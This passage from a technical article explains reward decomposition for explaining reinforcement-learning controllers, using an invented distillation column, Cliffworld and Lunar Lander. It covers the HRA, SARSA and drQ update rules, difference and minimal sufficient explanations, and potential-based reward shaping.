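# Explaining a plant optimizer's moves by splitting its reward into objectives

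## The objectives inside a plant controller's reward

Reward decomposition explains the choices of a controller that has learned by trial and error to run a machine or a plant. Such a controller usually maximizes a single number, the reward, which combines everything its designers care about, such as the cost of energy, the quality of the product, the amount produced, and a penalty for breaking a limit. Under reward decomposition, the designers keep these parts separate, and the controller learns a forecast for each. Someone watching the plant can then see more than the total, for example that a given move raises energy costs but protects quality.

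The method belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field in which Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Some explanations are accounts that someone constructs after the decision. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such accounts can be plausible without being valid, and that they then raise trust without justification. Forecasts have a firmer basis if they add up to the number the controller maximizes, which depends on how the designers built the reward.

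### A distillation column as a learning problem

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The feed enters a tall vessel partway up. A heat exchanger at the base, called the reboiler, uses steam to turn liquid into vapour. The vapour grows richer in the lighter substance as it rises, then condenses at the top. Part of the condensed liquid, the reflux, flows back down the column, and the rest leaves as product. The heavier substance leaves at the bottom. More than 40,000 such columns operate in the United States, and distillation accounts for about 40% of the processing energy in refining and continuous chemical production, according to *Lessons Learned on Binary Distillation Column Control Scheme Design* (2024). More steam and more reflux generally make the products purer but raise the energy bill. Exceeding the purity specification always takes extra energy in realistic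 columns, according to *Active Constraint Regions for Economically Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns*, so a plant saves money by running close to the specification but risks missing it by running too close.

An engineer describes the column to a reinforcement learning algorithm in a few standard terms. The *state* is what the controller can observe at one moment: temperatures, pressures, liquid levels and flows. The *action* is what it can set, here the flows of reflux and of steam to the reboiler. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. The *reward* is a number that the engineer's formula returns after each action. In the distillation example of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer for beginners, the reward measures only how far the two products are from their target compositions. A plant's owner would also want it to include the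 cost of steam.

The controller should maximize reward over time and not just at the next step, so the engineer also picks a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and one step a minute, a reward that arrives 100 minutes from now counts for about 37% of its face value. The *Q-value* of an action is then the discounted total of all future rewards that the controller can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

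$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action being considered, π the policy and *R* the reward. The expectation 𝔼 averages over what the controller cannot predict, such as a change in the feed. *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated process-control problems, uses the same definition. Because the definition assumes that the controller follows the policy after taking *a*, a Q-value describes that move together with all the moves the policy will make after it.

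### What an operator needs to know about a surprising move

Since 2022, a reinforcement learning algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa has controlled a column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could, an ENEOS manager says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the algorithm used 40% less steam than manual control. These are the companies' own figures, but their account of the people in the control room is not especially flattering and seems believable. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators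 rang him several times during the first 35 days of continuous operation to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of.

Operators had this trouble long before plants used reinforcement learning. Model predictive control, an advanced method widely accepted in the process industries, uses a model of the plant to choose the combination of moves that best serves several weighted aims. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, describe operators who switch such a controller off when they do not understand its moves and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Other operators hand all responsibility to it. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, also refer to numerous reports of operators disabling controllers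 they could not understand.

Forbes and colleagues give an example from papermaking in which a sound move looks like a mistake. Two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points, and a disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With a separate control loop for each, the first moisture returns to target, but the second stays off because its steam pressure hits its limit. The predictive controller lets the first moisture drop below target because this brings the second closer. To someone used to separate loops, this looks like an overreaction, because the first moisture reading alone doesn't show the trade-off.

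Operators need to be able to judge the controller's moves rather than simply trust them. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, note that a correct move can be non-intuitive, but that moves after a failure or a disturbance can be completely inappropriate. They add that a plant sometimes runs in conditions the controller was not designed for. The operator is responsible in either case, and so has to tell a deliberate trade-off from a mistake, often quickly. It helps to know what the move should gain, what it gives up, where the plant is heading and which limits are active. Showing more figures is not enough. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, found that the displays of the time, with tables of numbers across several pages, gave operators poor support for monitoring and diagnosis.

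Suppose the controller of a distillation column raises the reboiler steam when the operator expected it to hold the steam steady. Its Q-value is 12 for raising steam and 8 for holding it. (All the numbers about this column, here and later, are invented.) These values confirm that the controller rates raising steam higher, which the operator could already tell from the move. The extra 4 might come from purer product, despite higher energy use. It might equally come from pushing more material through the column, despite lower purity. An operator who knows that the next shipment has a tight specification would let the steam rise in the first case and intervene in the second, but can't tell from the two Q-values which case it is.

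### Why the parts add up to the whole

The remedy starts with the formula for the reward. If the designers wrote it as a weighted sum of *m* reward components, it has the form

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

where one component might be the cost of energy and another a charge for product outside the specification. The component weight $w_i$ fixes how much each of them counts. Every component gets a Q-value of its own, the component value $Q_i$, which follows the definition above with $R_i$ in place of $R$. The Q-value of the whole reward is the composite value. Putting the weighted sum into its definition gives

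$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\right]=\sum_{i}w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_i(s_t,a_t)\right]=\sum_{i}w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

with every expectation starting from state *s* and action *a*. The middle step changes the order of adding, so that each component runs through time before the components come together, and moves the constant weights outside. It also uses the linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the things in the sum depend on each other. Energy and quality in a column certainly do. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the proof in full and use it to build controllers whose critic, the part that estimates values, has one output for each component.

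The result holds for any policy, good or bad, as long as the policy and discount factor are the same throughout. *DriveZero* (2026), an automated driving system whose critic has eight outputs, relies on this when it adds them into one total. Because the component values don't include the weights, an engineer can also change a weight and recompute the composite value of the present policy without retraining. The recomputed value doesn't show what the controller would do after retraining under the new weight, which MacGlashan and colleagues list among the limits of their method.

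Linearity requires only that the components add up to the reward. Each component can itself be non-linear, because the derivation doesn't depend on how it is calculated, so the requirement is less restrictive than it may sound for a process like distillation. In *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning* (2022), where the task is to design distillation columns rather than run them, the reward is the revenue from the top and bottom streams minus annual cost minus a penalty. A stream earns revenue only at the specified purity of 95%, so revenue jumps from zero to its full amount at that threshold. The reward is still a sum, because the jump happens inside one component. However, designers can't divide the reward into components arbitrarily. If a plant's revenue is tonnes times a premium for purity, revenue can be a component, but tonnes and purity can't be separate components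 because their values don't add up to revenue.

### Two moves on the column, split

With every component weight set to 1, the two moves on the invented column look like this:

| Reward component | Raise steam | Hold steam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Energy | −40 | −34 |
| Quality | −5 | −14 |
| Throughput | 60 | 62 |
| Penalty | −3 | −6 |
| **Composite value** | **12** | **8** |

Energy is negative because steam costs money. Quality is the expected charge for product outside the specification, throughput is the income from the amount produced, and the penalty applies when the liquid at the base of the column nears its upper limit, which extra boiling helps to prevent. Raising steam is worse by 6 on energy and by 2 on throughput. It is better by 9 on quality and by 3 on the penalty, which leaves the margin of 4. The operator can now see a trade of energy for quality and judge it against what else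 is going on in the plant. (Researchers call such a component-by-component subtraction a difference explanation.)

The −40 is the discounted total of all future energy costs, not just the cost of the extra steam. Likewise, the gap of 6 between the two moves includes both the steam the controller adds now and whatever it spends or saves later as a result. These figures are learned estimates, which MacGlashan and colleagues caution against treating as ground truth. A critic can get the total right and the split wrong, for example by estimating energy 5 too low and quality 5 too high. If a faulty sensor reports a false temperature, the error also affects every component value that depends on that temperature, so a plausible split is not evidence that the instruments are working.

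The column also shows why all the component values must refer to one policy. Suppose the quality estimate assumed a controller that optimized only quality from the next step onward. That controller would repair most of the harm from holding steam by raising it a minute later, so the quality value of holding might be −3 instead of −14, and that of raising −2 instead of −5. The totals would then be 19 for holding and 15 for raising, which reverses the ranking. But the actual controller will not make that repair, because it must also limit steam costs. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, has this problem. MacGlashan and colleagues write that it does not converge to the best overall policy because each of its value functions is optimal only for its own component.

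### Where industrial rewards depart from a plain sum

In a comment that Yokogawa published, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. The institute developed the Yokkaichi algorithm with Yokogawa. Designing a reward function usually involves more than adding up business objectives.

- **Shaping terms.** Engineers often reward intermediate progress so that the controller learns faster, and these terms then take their place beside energy and quality although they earn the plant's owner nothing.
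- **Constraint penalties.** In practice, process-control engineers mostly handle hard limits through penalty terms, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) observes, which turns a limit that the plant must not cross into a cost that the controller can weigh against profit.
- **Changing weights.** A weight need not stay constant, and for a stirred-tank reactor *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that grows during the run, so that the later, nearly steady stage counts for more than the start.
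- **Non-additive combinations.** *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a composite reward as a general function of its components, which need not be a sum, and the reward in *DriveZero* multiplies six measures of driving together, so that the derivation above cannot give each of the six a value of its own.

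## The first explanations from split values: a grid world and a lunar lander

Researchers first split rewards to learn better or faster, and only later to explain. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds a controller out of subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each possible action and takes the action with the highest sum. A subagent can sometimes ignore many of the full task's states and actions, which leaves it less to learn. The controller reaches the best overall policy if each subagent uses Sarsa, which learns from the actions the controller actually takes, but not if each uses Q-learning on its own reward.

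The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) still uses Q-learning on each component. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues knowingly gave up the guarantee of an optimal policy for values that are easier to learn. They tested HRA on Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and dodges ghosts. With a separate value for every pellet, fruit and ghost, their program scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

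The values behind that score were good enough for playing well, but they would have made a poor explanation. For Ms. Pac-Man the team departed from HRA's usual rule, and each value estimated what a player moving at random would collect. These values add up exactly to the value of the whole reward under random play, because the derivation in the previous section holds for any policy. But the program did not move at random, so the values did not predict what it would collect. The team also had to rescale the values of pellets and fruit, because the ghost values outweighed them once only a few pellets remained.

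At Oregon State University, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) kept the components separate for a different purpose in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They wanted a programmer to be able to see why a program had chosen one option over another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, an overlapping team, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), asked which learning rule produces component values suitable for such explanations.

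### Three update rules and the policies they describe

A controller of this kind improves its estimates one step at a time. It takes action *a* in state *s*, receives the component reward $r_i$ and arrives in a new state *s′*. It then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a better-informed one:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')\right]$$

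The term in square brackets combines the reward just received with the controller's estimate of future rewards, which depends on the action *a′* it is supposed to take next. Juozapaitis and colleagues write HRA, decomposed SARSA and decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) as a single algorithm in which only the choice of *a′* differs.

| Rule | Next action *a′* used for component *i* | Policy that $Q_i$ describes |
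|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component *i* alone: $\arg\max_{a}Q_i(s',a)$ | One that serves only component *i* |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the controller actually takes next | The one followed in training, random trials included |
| drQ | The best action for the sum: $\arg\max_{a}\sum_j Q_j(s',a)$ | One that always takes the highest composite value |

A controller needs random trials to learn what happens when it takes actions it currently values less. A common scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action in a small fraction ε of steps and the highest-valued action in the rest. Engineers usually switch off the random actions after training. The controller then follows its *greedy policy*, always taking the action with the highest composite value, and this is the policy an operator wants explained.

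The invented column shows how far the rules can differ. Suppose the component values in the earlier table still hold a minute from now. HRA takes the better figure in each row: −34, −5, 62 and −3. These add up to 20, although raising steam is worth only 12 and holding it 8. The controller could get 20 only by raising the steam and holding it steady at once. Under drQ, every component uses the figure for raising steam, the better move overall, and the sum is 12. If the controller uses decomposed SARSA and picks randomly between the two moves in 10% of steps, with equal odds, it holds steam 5% of the time and the sum averages 11.8.

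*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) traces HRA's systematic excess to the order of two operations. The correct calculation adds the components and then takes the maximum over actions, while HRA takes each component's maximum and then adds. HRA's result is never lower, and it is higher whenever no single action is best for every component. In a plant, energy and quality conflict most of the time, so HRA would usually overestimate.

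The same error can stop a controller from acting at all. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or collect one of two rewards, either of which ends the run. Collecting either reward is worth 1. Staying is worth 2γ under HRA, where γ is the discount factor, because each component's value is calculated as if the agent will collect that component's reward at the next step. If γ is above 0.5, the agent therefore stays put at every step. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor.

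Decomposed SARSA has a milder fault. Its component values are correct for the policy the controller followed in training, but they include the consequences of random trials that it no longer makes in operation. The error of 0.2 on the column is small, but it would be larger if the liquid at the base were close to its upper limit. A random cut in steam could then push the level over the limit, and the penalty value would include accidents that happen only in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that making fewer random trials does not fix this. An explanation compares the chosen move with a rejected one, and the controller learns what rejected moves lead to only by trying them.

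### What the convergence theorem for drQ covers

Juozapaitis and colleagues took the drQ rule from work by Kok and Vlassis in 2004 on teams of cooperating agents. Laroche and colleagues had meanwhile analysed the same idea for a single agent. They showed that if every component observes the full state, adding up the component updates gives

$$\sum_i Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\sum_i Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_i Q_i(s',a')\right]$$

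where *r* is the whole reward. This is ordinary Q-learning, so the composite value converges to the right answer under the usual conditions. It does not follow that the split converges too, because errors in two components can cancel in the total.

The theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues deals with the split. Its conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning: the controller must update its estimate for every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Then, with probability 1,

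$$Q_i^{t}(s,a)\;\to\;Q_i^{\pi^*}(s,a)\qquad\text{for every component, state and action,}$$

where *t* counts the updates and π* is the policy that is optimal for the whole reward. Each component value thus settles on the true forecast for the controller's final policy.

The proof needed an extra step because standard proofs for Q-learning rely on each update, on average, shrinking the distance to the correct answer by a fixed factor. A single drQ component doesn't have this property early on, because the action that is best for the sum keeps changing and the target changes with it. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the property holds after a finite number of updates, though their paper only outlines the argument and refers to a longer version for the full proof. The correct split can also depend on how the controller breaks exact ties, because two optimal policies have the same composite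 value but can divide it differently. For example, one may have more energy cost and less off-specification product than the other.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only controllers that store a separate number for every pair of state and action. A distillation column has continuous temperatures, pressures and levels, so a table can't hold all the values and a neural network has to estimate them. Juozapaitis and colleagues' version for networks, drDQN, keeps the same rule for choosing the next action but has no guarantee. Other researchers have also used the rule with networks. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², a method close to HRA except that its update uses the action that is best for the sum. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains one network per component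 for a robot that chooses where to act by picking a point in a camera image. Every network learns from the point with the highest total.

All these controllers choose from a finite list of actions. Steam flow can take any value in a range, so controlling it requires a different kind of learner, such as the one MacGlashan and colleagues built.

### From component values to an explanation

With sound component values, the explanation itself takes only subtraction. Erwig and colleagues define the difference explanation (RDX) of a preferred action $a_1$ over an alternative $a_2$ as the list of differences

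$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_i(s,a_1)-Q_i(s,a_2)$$

with one bar per component in a chart. If the component weights are not all 1, each difference has to be multiplied by its weight before the bars add up to the gap in composite value. For raising steam over holding it, the list is −6 for energy, +9 for quality, −2 for throughput and +3 for the penalty.

Throughput is 60 for the chosen move and 62 for the alternative, so the difference of −2 counts slightly against the controller's choice. Without the subtraction, an operator might well conclude that the controller chose the move to raise output, because throughput has the tallest bars in a chart of the raw component values. Throughput may still matter to the controller in general. The difference is small because the same policy takes over a minute after either move and keeps production up. An RDX explains one move against one alternative, which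 the person asking chooses.

A reward with a dozen components gives a dozen bars, so Erwig and colleagues also looked for the few that settle the matter. Their minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a set of disadvantages to it. The calculation starts with the total disadvantage of the preferred action:

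$$d=\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0}|\Delta_i|$$

The positive part of the MSX is then the smallest set *M* of components whose differences add up to more than *d*:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i>d$$

A program can find this set by taking the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d*. The negative part shows why none of these advantages can be left out. It uses the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one,

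$$v=\sum_{i\in\mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in\mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_i$$

and consists of the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds it:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in M}(-\Delta_i)>v$$

If several sets are equally small, Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum. If every difference favours the preferred action, they leave both sets empty.

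On the column, energy and throughput together give *d* = 8. Quality alone contributes 9, so MSX⁺ contains only quality. Removing quality leaves *v* = 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds that, so the tie rule picks the larger one, energy. The operator reads that the controller raised the steam for the sake of quality at the expense of energy. This is a fair summary, but it leaves out throughput.

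The shortening doesn't always work. Suppose the liquid at the base stands closer to its limit, so that extra boiling does more to avoid the penalty, while the product is less at risk:

| Reward component | Original differences | Liquid closer to its limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Energy | −6 | −6 |
| Quality | +9 | +5 |
| Throughput | −2 | −2 |
| Penalty | +3 | +7 |
| **Margin for raising steam** | **+4** | **+4** |

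The total disadvantage is still 8, but now neither advantage exceeds it alone, so MSX⁺ must include both the penalty and quality. Removing quality, the smaller advantage, gives *v* = 7. Energy's disadvantage is only 6, so MSX⁻ must include throughput as well. The margin is the same as before, but the MSX now contains all four components and is no shorter than the full explanation.

Small errors in the estimates can have the same effect. If the critic put the quality advantage in the original case at 7.5 instead of 9, the controller would still raise the steam, with a margin of 2.5. But quality would no longer outweigh the disadvantages by itself, and the MSX would grow from two components to four. An operator who saw two bars one minute and four the next might think the controller had changed its priorities. The full RDX would show that only the quality estimate had changed. An MSX also doesn't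 give the actual margin, which is 4 in the original case, while quality and energy differ by 3.

The evidence that an MSX is usually short comes from a small game. Erwig and colleagues tested an agent that has 100 steps to collect fruit at fixed places on a grid, where lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others. The reward has nine components, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one state, moving right beats moving up because three fruits contribute an advantage of 0.22 against total disadvantages of 0.20. Moving right beats moving left because one fruit contributes an advantage of 0.14 against total disadvantages of about 0.12. Over all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, a single component was enough in the vast majority of cases. An MSX may shorten explanations less for a plant, because a change in steam affects energy, quality and throughput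 all at once, whereas fruits lie in different places, so one step often clearly favours one of them. A summary is also less useful when the plant's reward has only four components.

Neither explanation shows when a gain or loss occurs. An energy bar of −6 may stand for a burst of steam in the next few minutes or a slightly higher bill all night. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by splitting the expected outcomes of an action by future time step, which would complement a split by objective.

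### Cliffworld and the phantom gold

Juozapaitis and colleagues used Cliffworld, a grid world small enough to solve exactly, to check whether learned component values are correct. Its cells can contain cliffs, a monster, gold bars or treasure, and the reward has one component for each of these four. The agent moves north, east, south or west. It loses 10 points at a cliff and 20 at the monster (2, according to the caption of their illustration), and gains 10 for a gold bar, 1 for the upper treasure and 15 for the lower one. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around the cliffs and along them to the lower treasure, avoiding the monster.

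They trained a controller with each of the three rules, using a simple linear network for each component, with only the agent's position as input. At intervals they extracted the greedy policy, calculated its true component values from the known rules of the grid, and measured the average absolute deviation of the learned values from the true ones. For drQ and decomposed SARSA the deviation fell to nearly zero, and both learned the best policy. HRA's deviation stayed large, and it failed at the task.

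These results are stronger evidence against HRA than against decomposed SARSA. In theory, SARSA's values should reflect the random moves made during training, which were never less than 10% of steps in this experiment. Yet its values were close to the true ones and looked much like drQ's in the state the team examined. The preference for drQ is therefore based mainly on the theorem and on the possibility that random moves could distort SARSA's values more where such moves are harmful.

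HRA failed in the cell directly below the treasure, where the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended, although one step up would have won the treasure. The total values alone did not show why. The component values showed that HRA predicted about the same treasure for every direction, but also predicted gold for the three moves that did not end the episode. HRA estimated the gold value as if the agent would next fetch the gold among the cliffs, and the treasure value as if it would step up to the treasure.

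Suppose a treasure worth 15 is one step up and a gold bar worth 10 would take another ten steps to reach. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, stepping up is worth 15. Bumping into the wall delays the treasure by one step, which lowers its value to 14.85, but the gold adds about 9, for a total of nearly 24. The agent faces the same comparison after each bump, so it never collects either. This is the kind of attractor that Laroche and colleagues had described.

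HRA's gold bar correctly shows why the controller chose its move, because the controller compared exactly these numbers and the predicted gold decided the move. But the bar is false as a forecast, since no gold will ever arrive. A developer looking for a bug needs the numbers the controller used, and here they made the fault easy to find. The false forecast doesn't help an operator, who needs to know what the plant will do when deciding whether to let a move stand.

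### Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a standard simulated task in which a controller brings a small spacecraft down on a landing pad. At each step it fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. There are separate penalties for main-engine and side-engine fuel. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the task's existing shaping term into four parts, for a stable angle, leg contact with the ground, closeness to the pad and low speed, which made eight components in all. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units, tiny by current standards. The controller learned to land safely and consistently with either drQ or decomposed SARSA, while HRA's policy got steadily worse.

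The team built an interface in which a user loads one or more trained controllers and a recorded run, steps through the run, and picks any two actions at any point to see the RDX and the MSX. Near the landing pad, the team expected the explanation for firing the main engine to be mainly about avoiding a crash. Instead, the parts of the shaping term for speed and distance to the pad dominated the MSX, and the crash penalty contributed little. They found the same at most other points they examined, in controllers that landed well. This surprised the team, but it is less surprising given that the controller receives shaping rewards throughout the flight and the crash penalty only once, at the end.

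An engineer would want to know this about a plant. If the bars for a column's controller mostly showed progress towards a set point and hardly any energy or quality, the controller might still run the column well, but the explanation would mostly cover things the plant's owner doesn't pay for. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, only their approach can reveal such dominance. That seems a little strong, since a developer can log the parts of a reward during a run and compare their sizes. But a log does not show what the rejected action would have led to.

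HRA's lander tended to crash, either by climbing out of the frame or by toppling over and falling. Shortly before one crash, the RDX for doing nothing over firing the main engine showed that doing nothing saved fuel and avoided the penalties for speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues interpret this as the controller ending the run early to avoid further penalties, which they attribute to HRA optimizing each component separately.

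The component values also exposed a fault in the training. Some of HRA's heads for penalties, such as the one for high speed, predicted large positive values, although those components could only give negative rewards in this set-up. The team traced the error to Adam, the widely used routine that adjusted the networks' parameters. Early in training, Adam's adaptive step sizes can push some of these estimates slightly above zero. The update rule then feeds the positive estimates into the next targets, and the error grows. A single total would have hidden this, because totals in this task can correctly be positive or negative.

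Engineers could use the same check without extra work. If a column's energy component contains only the cost of steam, it can never be positive, so a positive value is always an error. The check would miss smaller errors that don't give any value an impossible sign.

Juozapaitis and colleagues present these findings as case studies for reinforcement learning experts, whom they expected to benefit first. They could compare the learned values with exact ones in Cliffworld because it has few states and known rules. They had no exact values for Lunar Lander, where positions and speeds are continuous, so the evidence there is that developers used the bars to find faults they could then explain. At the time, the team was running a separate large study with non-experts.

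## Shaping terms added to guide learning

An untrained controller can keep a distillation column off specification for a long time while it tries random moves. If it is rewarded only for good product, it has little to learn from during that time. Engineers therefore add shaping terms, which reward progress. One term might reward the controller whenever a column temperature moves closer to its set point, the value the operators want it to hold. Another might penalize abrupt valve moves, because a controller that is still experimenting tends to move valves from one end of their range to the other.

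A badly chosen shaping term can make an optimizer learn the wrong behavior. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a short route. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back therefore earn a net 1 point, and the cyclist can repeat them forever. Similarly, a column's controller rewarded for moving the temperature towards its set point could let it drift away and collect the reward each time it brought the temperature back.

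### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to shaping terms that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher the closer the plant is to where it should be. When the plant goes from state *s* to state *s′*, the shaping term is

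$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

with the same discount factor γ that the controller uses for all its rewards. The controller gains credit when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls. If the states on Klassen's route have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step back costs an extra 3 points. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added shaping.

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with a potential-based term exactly when it is optimal without one. This holds for any potential, so a poor choice may slow learning but can't change which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other change preserves the optimal policies in every possible plant. Other changes may preserve them in a particular plant, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set for a given task.

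### A tall bar that cancels in the comparison

The theorem is about policies, but an explanation also needs the component value of the shaping term. Putting *F* into the definition of a Q-value gives

$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)\right]=-\Phi(s)$$

Every potential after the first appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign at the end of one step and a minus sign at the start of the next. Both terms have the same discount factor, so they cancel. Only the potential of the current state remains, and neither the move *a* nor the policy affects it. Klassen's slides give the same result for the whole reward, with shaping lowering the Q-value of every action in a state by Φ(*s*) under any policy.

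Suppose the potential of the invented column drops by 1 for every tenth of a degree between a temperature and its set point, and the temperature is now two degrees off. The potential is −20, so the component value of shaping is +20 for every move, whether or not the controller goes on to correct the temperature. If the controller returns the temperature to its set point within a minute, it receives 20 at once and nothing afterwards. If it leaves the temperature two degrees off forever, it receives 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 every minute, which also has a discounted total of 20.

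| Reward component | Raise steam | Hold steam | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy | −40 | −34 | −6 |
| Quality | −5 | −14 | +9 |
| Throughput | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| Penalty | −3 | −6 | +3 |
| Shaping | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Composite value** | **32** | **28** | **+4** |

In a chart of the raw component values, the shaping bar is taller than the bars for quality and the penalty. In the RDX, the shaping difference is zero, so it is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage and never enters the MSX. The raw bar is also easy to misread because it is positive and grows as the temperature moves further from its set point. It represents shaping reward the controller has not yet received.

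A better potential can make the raw chart even harder to read. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using each state's optimal value as its potential, but points out that this is circular because it requires the solution in advance. With that potential, every state's value under the best policy becomes zero, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. If raising steam is the best move on the column, the potential would be 12, and the composite values would be 0 for raising steam and −4 for holding it. The margin would still be 4, but the column would seem to earn nothing to an operator looking at the total.

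The converse also holds. If a shaping term has the same component value *g*(*s*) for every move, the term must on average equal *g*(*s*) − γ*g*(*s′*), which is the potential-based form with Φ = −*g*. A term can leave the policy unchanged without having this form. For example, a bonus for whichever move is already best would not change the policy but would still add a bar in that move's favour. A shaping bar that is clearly not zero therefore means that the term is not potential-based, the training set-up breaks one of the conditions below, or the critic's estimate is wrong.

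### When a potential-based term leaves a bar

The derivation assumes that the run never ends. A real column may come close to this, but engineers usually train the controller in a simulator and stop each run after a set time. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a run of *N* steps leaves an extra term, γ^*N*Φ(*s*_*N*), where *s*_*N* is the state in which the run stops. The controller's moves affect where the run stops, so this term can change the policy. In the paper's example, one end state earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the controller learns to end in the state that earns nothing.

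Suppose that on the column, one move leads to a final potential of −10 and another to −30. With γ = 0.99, their shaping bars differ by 7.3 after a 100-minute run but by less than 0.2 after an eight-hour run. Grześ's remedy removes the difference entirely by setting the potential to zero in the state where a run stops, even if it stops at a time limit. The same state keeps its usual potential when a run only passes through it. Dropping just the last shaping reward doesn't work, because the same problem can then arise one step earlier.

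A programmer can also easily leave out the discount and write the term as the new potential minus the old one. That is the same as adding a second term to the correct one:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets still cancels over time. The rest is a running charge, which at γ = 0.99 comes to 1% of the potential every minute. The component value becomes

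$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=-\Phi(s)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)\right]$$

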